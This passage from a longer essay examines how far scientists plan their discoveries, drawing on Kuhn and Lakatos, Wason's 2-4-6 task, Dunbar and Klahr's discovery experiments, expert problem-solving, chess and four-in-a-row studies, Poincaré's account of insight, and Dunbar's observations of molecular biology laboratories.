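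The case also fits badly with the order of events in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. According to Potters, several historians have complained that Kuhn's own book on Planck describes no crisis before 1906, when Albert Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest rederived the formula by assuming that energy is quantized. Kuhn thought the case fit well enough. If his critics are right, a revolution can begin while most physicists are satisfied with their theories, and scientists can't rely on a crisis as the signal to look for a new framework.

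### Lakatos's long plans

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists plan much further ahead than Kuhn allowed. He described science as a competition between *research programmes*, each with a "hard core" of claims that its supporters refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when observations disagree. Each programme also has a *positive heuristic*, a set of hints for improving the belt. Scientists draw up most of these hints in advance, in an order that does not depend on which anomalies turn up.

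His main example is Newton's theory of the planets, which he breaks into a series of models:

1. A single point-like planet moves around a fixed, point-like Sun.
2. Sun and planet both revolve around their common centre of gravity.
3. Several planets move around the Sun without attracting one another.
4. The Sun and planets become balls with a size.
5. The balls spin and wobble.
6. The planets attract one another.
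7. The planets bulge.

Newton knew the early models were false, so he learned nothing new from observations that contradicted them. Lakatos says that most of the later models were foreseeable from the start, which is plausible, because anyone who simplifies a problem on purpose knows which simplifications are left to remove. But Newton still had to work out the mathematics for removing them. According to Lakatos, the step from treating the sun and planets as points to treating them as balls was hard enough to delay the *Principia* by more than a decade.

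Lakatos is a less reliable guide to what scientists planned. He calls his histories "rational reconstructions", meaning that he tells the story as it should have gone and compares it with the facts afterwards, if at all. He says that Niels Bohr planned a whole series of atomic models "right at the start", including one with a spinning electron, but admits in a footnote that Bohr accepted electron spin only in 1926. Kuhn complained that Lakatos was also badly wrong to dismiss the role of a known formula for hydrogen's spectral lines in Bohr's work. Simon and Newell admitted to tidying their own research strategy in the same way.

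Another of Lakatos's examples is evidence against long plans. In 1815 the physician William Prout proposed that all atoms are made of hydrogen, so atomic weights should be whole numbers, but many measured weights were not. Prout's followers spent the rest of the century improving purification methods to remove the discrepancies, and some gave up. In the early twentieth century, Ernest Rutherford's school found that a chemically pure element can be a mixture of atoms with different weights, which chemical methods cannot separate. The idea came from a distant line of research, and Lakatos says that without this stimulus Prout's followers never dreamt of building centrifuges to separate elements. They had a goal, a method and decades of persistence, but they were using chemical methods on a problem that only physical ones could solve.

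Lakatos's examples are compatible with Kuhn's main point. Newton's successive models all belong to one framework, and Kuhn readily placed the puzzles of normal science in Lakatos's protective belt. Lakatos adds that some theorists can see many steps ahead within that belt, particularly when their remaining difficulties are mathematical.

### Are there revolutions at all?

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin thought Kuhn had exaggerated the break between frameworks, since many physicists lived through the change from Newton's physics to Einstein's and could give reasons for changing their minds. He compared Kuhn to the geologists who explained the Earth's history by catastrophes. As they learned more, they had to assume more and smaller catastrophes, until these looked like ordinary geological processes. If scientific revolutions also come in all sizes, then conceptual change in science is continual,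 and it is better to think of small changes as variations from which the scientific community selects a few.

Kuhn replied that geologists still distinguish earthquakes from erosion. He also said that one has to ask for whom a change is revolutionary. The discovery of oxygen overturned chemists' ideas about burning, but to most astronomers it was one more gas. This is a sensible answer, though Kuhn admitted that when asked whether a particular development was normal or revolutionary, he usually didn't know. If the difference is one of degree, so is the limit on planning, and a scientist who can't foresee a new theory of matter may still foresee a modest change to one concept.

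L. Pearce Williams, a historian at the same symposium, made the more basic complaint that neither Kuhn nor Popper had hard evidence of what most scientists do. Michael Faraday's published papers of the 1830s look like perfect puzzle-solving, but his diary and letters show him testing fundamental ideas about matter and force from 1821 on.

In *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts*, Alexander Krauss examines over 750 major discoveries, including all those that won a Nobel Prize, along with major methods and whole fields, to see whether they were later abandoned. Scientists had abandoned only 1% of the discoveries, and had completely abandoned none of the major methods or fields. In *Science of science*, he adds that Kuhn took his examples largely from physics up to the early twentieth century.

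Krauss's figures are good evidence that scientists do not regularly start again from nothing. They are weaker evidence against Kuhn, because a result can survive when its framework does not. Engineers used Newton's mechanics to send people to the Moon, as *Revolutionary Science* notes, although physicists no longer thought it exactly true. Planck's formula also survives, but the classical theory he tried to derive it from does not, so a count of abandoned discoveries would miss that upheaval. The sample probably also makes abandonment look rarer than it is, because prize committees prefer results that have held up, and few people would list a discarded theory such as phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire, as a major discovery.

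Another way to estimate how often scientific revolutions happen is to use citations. The *disruption index* of a paper is (F − B) / (F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. With F = 60, B = 20 and R = 20, the index is 0.4. A high score suggests that later scientists no longer needed the earlier work. But Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index*, report mixed evidence that it identifies landmark papers, and some Nobel-winning papers may score no higher than ordinary ones. They plan to ask immunologists which papers revolutionized their field and compare the answers with the scores. Until somebody has done this, we can't use the index to estimate how often revolutions happen.

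### Work for a short-range planner

On Kuhn's account, someone who can plan only a step or two ahead could do most of science. Her community has already given her a goal and a test, so she could measure a known constant more precisely, look for an element where the periodic table has a gap, or extend a theory to a harder case. The work might take great ingenuity and many years, but each day she could check whether the remaining discrepancy had shrunk. Planning further ahead would help her mainly in mathematical work like Newton's, where she could list her simplifications and remove them in a sensible order.

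She could also do much of the work that leads to a revolution. The Berlin experimenters who exposed the failure of Wien's formula were interested in black-body radiation partly because they wanted better standards of measurement, and Planck's own steps in 1900 were short. But she could not choose the new framework as her goal and work backwards from it, and on Kuhn's account a planner with a much longer horizon couldn't either.

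## Experiments on how people discover rules

Historians can only infer what Planck expected before each step he took in 1900. Psychologists can avoid this problem by giving volunteers a small, invented discovery to make and asking them to explain their thinking as they work. The psychologists know the right answer beforehand, see the false starts, and can count the people who fail, whom histories of discovery usually leave out.

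### Three numbers

Peter Wason, a psychologist at University College London, ran the best-known of these experiments. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), he gave 29 psychology undergraduates the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that the numbers followed a simple rule. Each student then wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each choice, and Wason said whether each set followed the rule. He asked the students to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

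The rule was that the numbers must increase. Six students announced the correct rule on their first try. Twenty-two announced a wrong rule first, most often that the numbers go up in twos, and one never announced a rule.

One 19-year-old tried 1 3 5, then 16 18 20, then 99 101 103, and proposed that the numbers go up by two. When Wason rejected this, she proposed that the middle number is the average of the outer two, and later that adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second gives the third. These last two rules are equivalent. She gave up after 45 minutes. A 25-year-old began almost as narrowly, with even numbers going up by two, but then tried even numbers going up by four, the reversed set 6 4 2, and sets with uneven gaps such as 8 54 98 and 1 17 23. Each unexpected "yes" removed a condition she might have thought necessary, and she found the rule after nine sets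 and nine minutes.

Students who were right the first time had tried eight sets on average, compared with fewer than four for those who were wrong. In 18 of the 22 wrong cases, the student's reason for choosing the first set reappeared in the rule. Even after Wason rejected a rule, the student's next set conformed to it more than half the time.

Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a problem doesn't look scientific. He allowed that some students, used to number puzzles with one right continuation, may have assumed that only one rule could fit 2 4 6. That assumption might explain a first mistake, but not the later mistakes of the nine students who announced two or more wrong rules, because by then they had learnt that several rules fit.

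### When it pays to test positive cases

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, partly defend people like the 19-year-old. They argue that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is really a *positive test strategy*, which means testing cases that should have the property in question if the hypothesis is true. Someone who does this may be sincerely trying to prove herself wrong.

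Suppose that 10 compounds out of 1,000 kill a certain bacterium. A chemist believes that these are the 10 compounds that contain a certain ring of atoms, but only 5 of those work, and the other 5 effective compounds lack the ring. She has a 1 in 2 chance of finding out that she is wrong if she tests a compound with the ring, but only a 5 in 990 chance, or about 1 in 200, if she tests one without it. She should therefore test the compounds that she expects to work.

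The same strategy failed in Wason's task because the students' rules were too narrow. Every set that goes up in twos is in increasing order, so a student who tests only such sets will always hear "yes". She would learn much more from sets that break her rule. Three different numbers picked at random are in increasing order one time in six, so six random sets would expose her mistake about two times in three.

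Positive tests therefore work well when the property is rare and most guesses about it are wrong, which is probably common in science. But the chemist and the student can't tell which situation they are in. Klayman and Ha's argument weakens the charge that Wason's students were irrational, though it does little to defend those who kept testing a rule that Wason had already rejected.

### A toy tank

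Wason gave his students the first example, and they only had to think of numbers to test, but in most research choosing a good experiment is a problem in itself. Kevin Dunbar and David Klahr, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, studied how people search for a rule and choose experiments at the same time. They used BigTrak, a toy tank that carries out a list of instructions typed on its back.

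Dunbar and Klahr (1988), in *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, taught 20 undergraduates every key on a programmable tank except one, marked RPT for "repeat", and asked them to find out what it did. The students, who had all done some programming, had 45 minutes and talked aloud as they worked. The key takes a number N and makes the tank repeat the last N instructions once. Nobody guessed this at the start, and 17 of the 20 assumed that N was the number of repetitions.

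Dunbar and Klahr describe the students as searching two problem spaces, one of hypotheses about the key and one of experiments they could run. What a student finds in either space can guide the search in the other. *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988) gives the full model. Some experiments are nearly useless, such as the program "forward 1, repeat 1", because almost every hypothesis predicts the same movement. The program "forward 1, fire once, turn right, repeat 2" is more useful. The tank will fire and turn right once more if N selects how many steps to repeat, and will do something different if N counts repetitions.

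One quick student first thought the key repeated the whole program N times, then that it repeated the last step N times. To check the second idea, he typed "forward 2, turn left 30, repeat 4" and expected a long left turn. The tank ran both steps twice. He called this strange, ran the same program again, and then proposed the correct rule.

Nineteen of the 20 students succeeded. Dunbar and Klahr sorted all 20 by how they reached the idea that N selects steps. Seven, whom they call *theorists*, worked it out from results they already had. They had seen the key sometimes repeat one step and sometimes a whole program, so they inferred that the amount repeated must vary. The other 13, the *experimenters*, ran out of hypotheses, changed the program and the value of N to see what would happen, and recognized the rule when they tried an informative program like the one with three steps.

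| Average per student | Theorists (7) | Experimenters (13) |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 11.4 | 24.5 |
| Experiments | 9.3 | 18.4 |
| Experiments without a stated hypothesis | 0.8 | 6.1 |

The theorists needed half as many experiments, but this doesn't prove that theorizing is the better method, because Dunbar and Klahr defined the groups by how each student found the answer. Students who happened to think of it early would end up among the theorists. The experimenters' seemingly aimless phase also worked, which supports trying things out when one has no more ideas.

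In a second study, ten other undergraduates had to list several ways the key might work before they touched it. Five listed the right one. All ten then solved the problem, averaging 6.2 minutes and 5.7 experiments. Listing alternatives first seems to have saved a lot of work, though Dunbar and Klahr designed the study to test whether people could find the rule from memory alone, not to compare speeds.

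Children did much worse than the adults. Of 22 eight- to eleven-year-olds who had taken a programming course, two found the rule, yet 14 were certain they had found it. The children ran the same share of their programs (17%) in the most informative region as the adults. When they saw that "repeat 2" had produced one repetition, some decided that the tank repeats N minus one times, or N/2 times. They had seen the decisive evidence but still assumed that N counts repetitions.

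### The genetics laboratory

*Scientific Reasoning Strategies in a Simulated Molecular Genetics Environment* (Dunbar, 1989) replaced the toy with a real scientific problem. The bacterium *E. coli* makes the enzymes that break down lactose, a sugar, only when lactose is present. Jacques Monod and François Jacob discovered how, and shared a Nobel Prize in 1965. Certain genes keep the enzyme-producing genes switched off until lactose arrives, which is called *inhibition*. The opposite, in which one gene switches others on, is called *activation*.

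Dunbar paid 20 McGill University undergraduates to work on a computer simulation for up to 90 minutes. They had taken one introductory biology course and knew nothing about how genes are controlled. He first trained them on a set of genes that worked by activation. They learned to choose an amount of lactose, delete a gene, add a second chromosome carrying a good copy of the missing gene, and see how much enzyme the cell produced. Then he gave them a new set of genes, told them that three genes named I, O and P might control the enzyme, and asked them to find out how. The simulation allowed 120 different experiments.

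In fact I and O worked by inhibition and P did nothing. The simplest experiments gave these amounts of enzyme:

| Gene deleted | No lactose | 200 micrograms of lactose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| P | 0 | 100 |
| O | 527 | 527 |
| I | 876 | 876 |

All 20 students began by supposing that one or more of the genes switched the enzyme on. If so, deleting the right gene should stop production, so they made it their goal to find the deletion that gave zero output. Eighteen of them spent their first three experiments deleting each gene in turn, keeping the amount of lactose the same. They never got zero output, and whether they found the answer depended on what they did next.

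Six students kept the same goal but accepted weaker evidence. Since no deletion stopped enzyme production, they reasoned that the controlling gene must be the one whose absence gave the least enzyme, which was P. But a normal cell, which has P, makes just as little. All six had also run at least one experiment with a second chromosome whose result contradicted their conclusion. None of them tested a cell without lactose, since that seemed pointless when looking for a gene that lactose turns on.

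Seven others also kept the goal and the standard. They worked through combinations of deletions, running more experiments than the first six and testing more of the possibilities. No combination gives zero when lactose is present, so they eventually gave up.

The remaining seven asked why the cells without I or O made so much enzyme. At first they thought that these two genes set how much enzyme the cells made. Then they noticed that the amount of lactose made no difference, tried adding none, and saw the enzyme appear anyway. Five of the seven, and no other participants, concluded that I and O hold production back. The other two kept their first idea.

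The five who succeeded took about as long as the fifteen who failed and ran about as many experiments, so effort doesn't explain the difference. But perhaps the students who succeeded were brighter and so more inclined to notice something odd. Dunbar therefore ran a second study with 20 students from the same population and changed the genes so that the original goal was attainable. P was now an activator, so deleting it stopped production. I and O worked as before.

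Nineteen of the 20 students found P, which they could have taken as the answer. Fourteen of the 20 discovered inhibition, 11 of them after finding the activator, compared with 5 of 20 in the first study. If the change had made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. The students also finished faster, in 38 minutes on average instead of 60, even though the mechanism was more complicated.

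Dunbar argues that the unmet goal had kept the students from considering anything else, and that once they met it they could ask about the leftover results. He thinks this accounts for some of the bias Wason found, because people cling to a goal of producing a certain result and never get back to questioning their hypothesis.

Another possible explanation is that students in the second study saw that deleting an activator in the new genes gave a result of zero, next to 527 and 876, and inferred from the contrast that I and O were doing something else. Dunbar's change gave students this information and also let them reach their goal of finding an activator, and his design can't separate the two effects.

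On either explanation, a fixed goal can stop someone from making a discovery that a revised goal would lead to. The students who kept hunting for a zero resemble Lehman and Stanley's robots, stuck in a dead end near the target. But the successful students were still trying to find out how the genes were controlled, as Dunbar had asked, and replaced only the smaller goal they had chosen for themselves. The old goal had also been useful, because an output of 876 is surprising only to someone who expected zero. Dunbar points out that a goal also keeps a search manageable by ruling out most hypotheses and experiments.

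### Students and scientists

Dunbar says he did not set out to simulate how Monod and Jacob worked, and his students had a much easier job. They knew that an answer existed and that it involved three named genes, which makes the task a puzzle in Kuhn's sense. Schunn and Klahr (1995) argue in *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* that scientists also have to search for ways to represent their data and for kinds of experiment to run. Dunbar's software gave his students a table of results and a menu of techniques, help that Ørsted's predecessors lacked.

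The simulation was also free of error. In a real laboratory, an unexpectedly high reading may come from a contaminated culture or a mislabelled dish, and a scientist who pursued every odd result would rarely finish anything. So the experiment probably exaggerates how often pursuing a surprising result is worthwhile. It is better evidence that people can explain such results away even with little at stake, because the six students who did so took less than an hour and had no career or favourite theory to protect.

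These tasks provide very little evidence about long plans. When an experiment takes a minute and costs nothing, people have no reason to plan more than the next few, and the three deletions that most of Dunbar's students began with are about as long a plan as is useful in the task. A biologist whose next experiment will take a year has good reason to think much further ahead. The short plans in these studies are partly a result of the design, so they are weak evidence against the claim that scientists plan years in advance.

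Experience could help or hinder discovery. A trained geneticist who already knew about inhibition might recognize it from one result, much as the theorists needed only half as many experiments. But after years of working on activation, she might be slower than a student to give it up as an explanation.

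## Planning and intuition in expert problem-solving

The students in Wason's and Dunbar's experiments were new to the tasks, whereas most scientists train for years before they discover anything. That training might let scientists plan further ahead, or it might make planning unnecessary. Psychologists have tried to find out which by comparing experts with novices, mostly in physics and board games.

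### One physics problem, solved in two directions

In 1980 Jill Larkin, John McDermott, Dorothea Simon and Herbert Simon published two papers on how people solve problems from a first physics course. Hambrick (1998) summarizes the one in *Science* and illustrates its main finding with a block sliding down a slope. The solver knows the slope's length L, its angle θ and the coefficient of friction μ, and has to find the block's speed v at the bottom. If the block starts from rest, four equations are enough. The mass cancels out, so the forces below are per kilogram. The acceleration due to gravity is g.

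| Step | Novice, starting from the unknown | Expert, starting from the givens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wants v. Picks v² = 2aL, but lacks the acceleration a | Knows θ, so finds how hard the slope presses on the block: N = g cos θ |
| 2 | Wants a. Picks a = g sin θ − f, but lacks the friction f | Knows N and μ, so finds f = μN |
| 3 | Wants f. Picks f = μN, but lacks N | Knows f and θ, so finds a = g sin θ − f |
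| 4 | Wants N. Picks N = g cos θ, and knows θ | Knows a and L, so finds v = √(2aL) |

The novice then has to go back up the chain and fill in the values. On a 10-metre slope at 30 degrees, with μ at 0.2, both solvers get a speed of about 8 metres per second.

The novice uses means-ends analysis, making each quantity she lacks her next goal. The expert calculates whatever the known quantities allow until she reaches the answer. If planning means choosing steps for where they lead, the novice seems to plan more. Chi, Glaser and Rees (1981), in *Expertise in Problem Solving*, found this counter-intuitive because the novice's method looks more sophisticated. They suggest that experts don't need complex plans for easy problems.

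The evidence for the contrast was thin at first. An earlier study by Simon and Simon, reviewed by Chi and colleagues, compared one expert with one novice. The expert was about four times as fast and made one remark per problem about his own progress, while the novice made five. Larkin, McDermott and colleagues (1980), in *Models of competence in solving physics problems*, then wrote a program for each type of solver, and the programs applied physical principles in much the same order as people did. But the programs don't work out what is physically happening in a problem, as experts do before they write any equation. Experts may do some of their planning at that stage.

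Experts also return to means-ends analysis when problems get harder. *Expert-Novice Differences in the Solving of a Basic Problem in Chemistry* (Heyworth, 1989) similarly found that school chemistry students chose a strategy according to how familiar the problem was. An expert physicist can work forward on a slope problem because she has seen many like it, which gives little reason to think she could do without a plan on a problem nobody has solved.

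### How practice turns one method into the other

Larkin also wrote a program that starts out solving problems as a novice does and comes to solve them as an expert does. It begins with a list of equations and uses means-ends analysis to choose among them. Whenever it finds a value, it stores a new rule. Suppose it needs an acceleration a and gets it from V = V₀ + at, where V₀ and V are the speeds before and after a time t. It then stores the rule "if V₀, V and t are known, a is known", and applies it whenever those three values turn up, whether or not it needs a. After enough problems, it works forward from the known values.

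Anderson's *Problem Solving and Learning* (1993) gives a more general theory of the same kind, in which people first solve problems by means-ends analysis, and practice then strengthens the rules they use. If this is right, an expert's intuition comes from plans she once had to work out. The program is only a sketch of how that could happen, though, because it unrealistically learns each rule from a single success and can't merge several steps into one, as experts often do.

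The Australian psychologist John Sweller found a problem with this theory. He recalls giving undergraduates puzzles in which they had to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 or subtracting a fixed number. The solution was always to alternate the two moves. The students solved the puzzles easily, but few noticed the pattern. In *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), he argued that means-ends analysis leaves little attention for learning, because the solver has to keep in mind the goal, her present position, the difference between them and any subgoals.

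Sweller and his colleagues tried removing the specific goal from practice problems. They asked students to find as many angles in a diagram as they could, instead of one particular angle. Students who practised this way tended to learn more and to start working forward from the given information sooner.

This is evidence that pursuing a goal can get in the way of learning, but like Lehman and Stanley's maze results, it comes from problems with few possibilities to explore. A school diagram has perhaps six angles that anyone can calculate, so a student who calculates them all will soon find the useful ones, whereas a physicist who calculated everything she could would never finish. Sweller's students also had a goal of sorts, since a teacher had chosen diagrams worth exploring.

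### Chess players and patterns

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. To his surprise, masters did not consider more moves than weaker players or look further ahead, and neither group looked more than about five moves ahead. But masters could reproduce a position from a game far better than weaker players after seeing it for five seconds.

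William Chase and Herbert Simon followed this up in 1973 and found that masters were no better than novices at remembering pieces placed at random, so masters did not simply have better memories. Players recalled pieces in bursts with pauses between them, and Chase and Simon treated each burst as one familiar pattern, or chunk. A master's chunks held three to six pieces, such as a castled king and the pawns around it, and a novice's held one. According to the textbook chapter *Applying Expertise to Problems*, they estimated that an expert may have up to 50,000 patterns in memory and a good player about 1,000.

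This evidence suggests that chess skill is mostly recognition, and that players search mainly to check the moves that come to mind through recognition. But remembering a position is different from choosing a move, and Chi and colleagues pointed out in 1981 that nobody had yet explicitly related the chunks to the skill they were supposed to explain.

### Four in a row

The more recent *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) found that players do look further ahead as they improve. The study used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions, yet is simple enough to model in detail.

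Their model chooses a move as follows:

1. It gives each position a quick score by counting features, such as unfinished rows, and weighting them.
2. It takes the most promising line of play so far, adds the possible next moves and scores the results.
3. It passes these scores back up the line, assuming that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player.
4. It drops moves that look bad, then returns to step 2 until it stops and plays the best move found.

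The model also leaves out some features at random to imitate lapses of attention. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted it to each person's moves and defined the person's *planning depth* as the length of the best line of play the fitted model found. It predicted about 41% of people's moves in games that were not used to fit it, far more than guessing would. The squares in its search also resembled the ones people looked at.

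Thirty people played for five sessions. Their planning depth rose by about one move and their strength by 90 Elo points, enough to score about 63% against their former selves. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Players did not get better at judging positions, and changes in how they judged them lowered their strength by about 7 points. These parts don't quite add up to the total, and all of the estimates have wide margins of error. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had played at least 100 games, planning depth also rose by nearly one move. These users did get better at judging positions, perhaps because they started out worse at it.

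The estimated depths of four to six moves are probably too high. Players reported looking less far ahead, and the model often keeps searching after it has settled on a move. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that depth still rose with experience when they made the model stop sooner. When another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, they planned deeper with more time but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

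In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) describe the study by van Opheusden and colleagues as a contribution to the old debate over whether expertise comes mostly from pattern recognition or from looking ahead. The players' results suggest that both can contribute. In a memory test, better players were better at reconstructing the features that the model uses to judge positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues think that players who see those features more clearly can judge more positions per second, and so look further ahead.

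Recognition can therefore replace planning in one task and extend it in another. The physicist with the sliding block has no opponent, and the values she calculates don't change, so she has nothing left to search once she recognizes the type of problem. A board-game player still has to search after recognizing the position, because the other player's moves are unknown. The players in the two studies also differed in experience. De Groot's weaker players already knew chess well, while people who have played a hundred games of four in a row are still near the start, where learning to look one more move ahead may be the easiest way to improve.

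In these games, experts look a few moves ahead, and they know the rules and the possible replies. So we can learn little from these studies about plans that last for months, or about research in which an experiment may produce an effect nobody has seen.

### Poincaré and the omnibus

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave the best-known account of a discovery made without conscious planning. In 1880 he was working on what he called *Fuchsian functions*. The sine function repeats when you add 360 degrees to the angle, and Fuchsian functions repeat under a more complicated set of transformations.

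Poincaré said that he spent two weeks trying to prove that what he later called Fuchsian functions could not exist. Then he drank black coffee one evening, could not sleep, and by morning had established that one class of them did. Next, he deliberately set out to write the functions as a ratio of two series, asking what properties the series must have and using an analogy with functions he already knew as a guide. He then left on a geological excursion and forgot about the mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus at Coutances, it came to him that the transformations he had used were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry, without anything in his earlier thoughts "seeming to have paved the way for it". He felt certain at once, and checked the result when he got home.

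Poincaré told this story nearly thirty years later, so it has the same weakness as Ørsted's and Hansteen's accounts. It also contains more planning than its reputation suggests. He had a goal from the start, although it was to prove the opposite of what he found. He reached the series by working back from what he wanted, and he already knew both the transformations and the geometry when the omnibus idea came to him. The episode was also far shorter than the years some mathematicians spend on one proof.

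In 1945 another French mathematician, Jacques Hadamard, published a book on mathematical invention that drew on Poincaré's account and his own questioning of mathematicians. He described invention as conscious preparation, then incubation (a period away from the problem), then sudden illumination and finally checking. Many of the mathematicians said they thought in vague images rather than words. But Hadamard asked successful mathematicians about their successes. Poincaré admitted that a feeling of certainty like the one on the omnibus sometimes turned out to be wrong, and people rarely write about those occasions in their memoirs.

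### Testing insight and incubation

In a 1987 study with David Wiebe, the psychologist Janet Metcalfe tested whether people can feel an insight coming. Participants rated every few seconds how "warm", or close to the solution, they felt. Some worked on algebra and others on puzzles. In one puzzle, a prisoner escapes from a tower with a rope half as long as he needs by splitting it lengthwise and tying the halves together. The ratings rose gradually for algebra, but for the puzzles they stayed low until just before the answer.

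A person can use means-ends analysis only if she can tell whether a step has brought her closer, and these solvers apparently couldn't. Their flat ratings don't measure what was happening outside awareness, though. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, Kiyokawa and Dienes describe one view that insight depends on special unconscious processes and another that it uses the same processes as ordinary problem-solving. One way to choose between them is to test whether talking aloud makes insight harder, as it might if the processes are unconscious. If it does, the think-aloud method that VanLehn, Dunbar and de Groot used may miss or disturb some of the most important thinking.

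Incubation is easier to test because an experimenter can give one group a break and make another continue. Sio and Ormerod combined 117 such studies in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009) and found that breaks improved performance by an average of about 0.32 standard deviations. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, combined 52 studies and found an average effect of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.53. An effect of 0.39 means someone who took a break would outscore someone who didn't about 61 times in 100.

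Sio and Ormerod also found that breaks helped more after longer preparation, which fits Poincaré's story. They found a smaller benefit when people did demanding work during the break, but Liu and colleagues found that it made no difference how demanding the work was. People in these studies took breaks between attempts at set puzzles, so we can't infer from the modest effect how much of Poincaré's theory came from being away from his desk.

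In two studies reported in *When the Muses Strike* (Gable, Hopper and Schooler, 2019), 98 and 87 professional physicists and writers reported their most creative idea of each day and what they had been doing when it came. About a fifth of the ideas came while they were neither working nor thinking about anything related to the idea. They rated these ideas as no more creative or important than the others, though according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Meandering Path to That ‘Aha!’ Moment*, participants were more likely to call them "aha" moments.

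Four-fifths of the ideas came while people were working or thinking about something related. Whether the remaining fifth is a lot depends on how much of the day people spend with their minds elsewhere. If it is more than a fifth, daydreaming produces fewer ideas per hour than work does. The feeling of revelation also seems to be a poor guide to quality, which may explain why flashes of insight are so prominent in memoirs.

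### Where hunches come from

Some people treat intuition as an alternative to planning, since a person who sees what to do doesn't need to work it out. Others, including Yudkowsky in his arguments about AI, treat it as the stored result of earlier goal-directed practice. The experiments with random chessboards support the idea that intuition is stored experience of some kind. If it were a separate talent, masters should have kept some of their advantage when the familiar patterns disappeared.

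But the experience experts draw on need not come from planning. Sweller's students got better at working forward when they had no particular goal, and chess players learn many patterns by replaying other people's games. To find out how much planning matters, researchers would have to follow people from their first lessons to expertise, with some practising towards set goals and others exploring. If intuition depends on having worked out plans, the explorers should do worse on new problems, even if they do well on familiar ones.

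Researchers could also ask scientists to write down their hunches before an experiment, with a confidence rating and any reasons they can give. If hunches come from experience, a scientist's hunches should lose most of their advantage over a beginner's when she works outside her own field. Researchers could use the same records to test Simon's and Campbell's theories, which predict different success rates. Memoirs can't settle this, because by the time Poincaré wrote about the omnibus he knew which of his hunches had been right.

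## Observing scientists at work in laboratories

Kevin Dunbar, who had helped run the experiments with the toy tank and the simulated genes, recorded scientists at work before anyone knew what they would find. He wanted to avoid two problems with other kinds of evidence. Scientists who write memoirs already know how their research turned out, and undergraduates in experiments face few of the difficulties of real research. Dunbar called his approach *in vivo* research, after the biologists' term for work on living organisms.

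### A year in four laboratories

Dunbar reports in *How scientists think* (1997) that he consulted other scientists, one of them a Nobel laureate, and identified six world-renowned molecular biologists at one American university. He was then on a sabbatical year at Stanford, according to The Transmitter's 2026 obituary, *In memoriam*. He chose four of the six laboratories to study. The largest, an immunology laboratory, had 22 postdoctoral fellows. The other three were much smaller and worked on bacteria, parasites and HIV.

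Dunbar spent four months getting to know the laboratories. Then he picked projects that had just started or were about to start, and by the end of the year he had data on 19 of them. Before a researcher presented results at the weekly laboratory meeting, Dunbar asked what she thought was going on, what the data meant and what she would do next. He recorded the meeting and interviewed her again afterwards. He also read grant proposals and draft papers. Transcribers with a background in molecular biology typed up the meetings, and independent coders sorted the statements into categories.

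Because Dunbar picked projects at the start, he recorded failures as well as successes. In the immunology laboratory, two of the four projects he followed led to discoveries, one failed and one made little progress. Neither he nor the scientists knew in advance which projects would succeed.

Dunbar had not planned to rely on the meetings, but he came to trust them more than interviews, laboratory notebooks or papers because the scientists often could not remember how they had arrived at an idea. When he interviewed them after a meeting, they rarely recalled the analogies made in it. Dunbar compares these analogies to scaffolding, which researchers take down once they have built the new idea, so the analogies seldom get into the notebook. Scientists at a meeting also talk aloud without being asked, whereas psychologists have to instruct volunteers solving puzzles to do so.

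But Dunbar's student Lisa Baker, who analysed four of the meetings for her master's thesis, *How Scientists Reason* (1994), points out that some theorizing probably happened in private conversations or when a researcher was alone. Her counts support this. The two post-docs who presented at those meetings produced 164 stretches of reasoning about surprising results, and 87 of them came unprompted, mostly in the prepared part of the talk. The post-docs had presumably done much of that thinking beforehand and tidied it for an audience, as Medawar said scientists do in papers. The recordings are therefore better evidence of how a group responds to results than of how one person gets an idea.

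### Analogies from close to home

Dunbar looked for analogies in 16 meetings, four from each laboratory, and found 99. Forty compared two things within the same organism, 57 compared one organism with another, and only two came from outside biology. The speakers used both of those to explain something. One scientist, warning that a laboratory technique that copies DNA a billion times will sometimes give the right answer by luck, said that a monkey would eventually type Shakespeare. Popular histories of science, by contrast, often credit discoveries to an analogy with something remote, such as the solar system for Rutherford's atom or a snake for Kekulé's ring of carbon atoms.

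Speakers used 45 of the analogies to explain something, 23 to form a hypothesis, 21 to design an experiment and 10 to fix one that had gone wrong. Twenty of the 23 used to form a hypothesis drew on another organism. When researchers compared things within one organism, they usually recalled a specific earlier experiment, most often from their own laboratory.

Thirty-one of the 57 comparisons between organisms came from database searches rather than from memory. A researcher would sequence a gene, search a database for similar genes and, if she found one whose function was known, guess that hers did the same job. She could plan the search without knowing what it would find, and a match gave her a hypothesis and often a method for testing it.

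Dunbar suspects that scientists used many of the famous distant analogies to explain finished ideas to other people, and he cites historians who doubt that the solar system or the snake played any part in the discoveries credited to them. His evidence comes from one field, which had an unusually good tool for finding close analogies, so it does not rule out distant ones elsewhere. But Planck's analogy was also close, since he took his counting method from another problem in the physics of heat.

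### How often results are surprising

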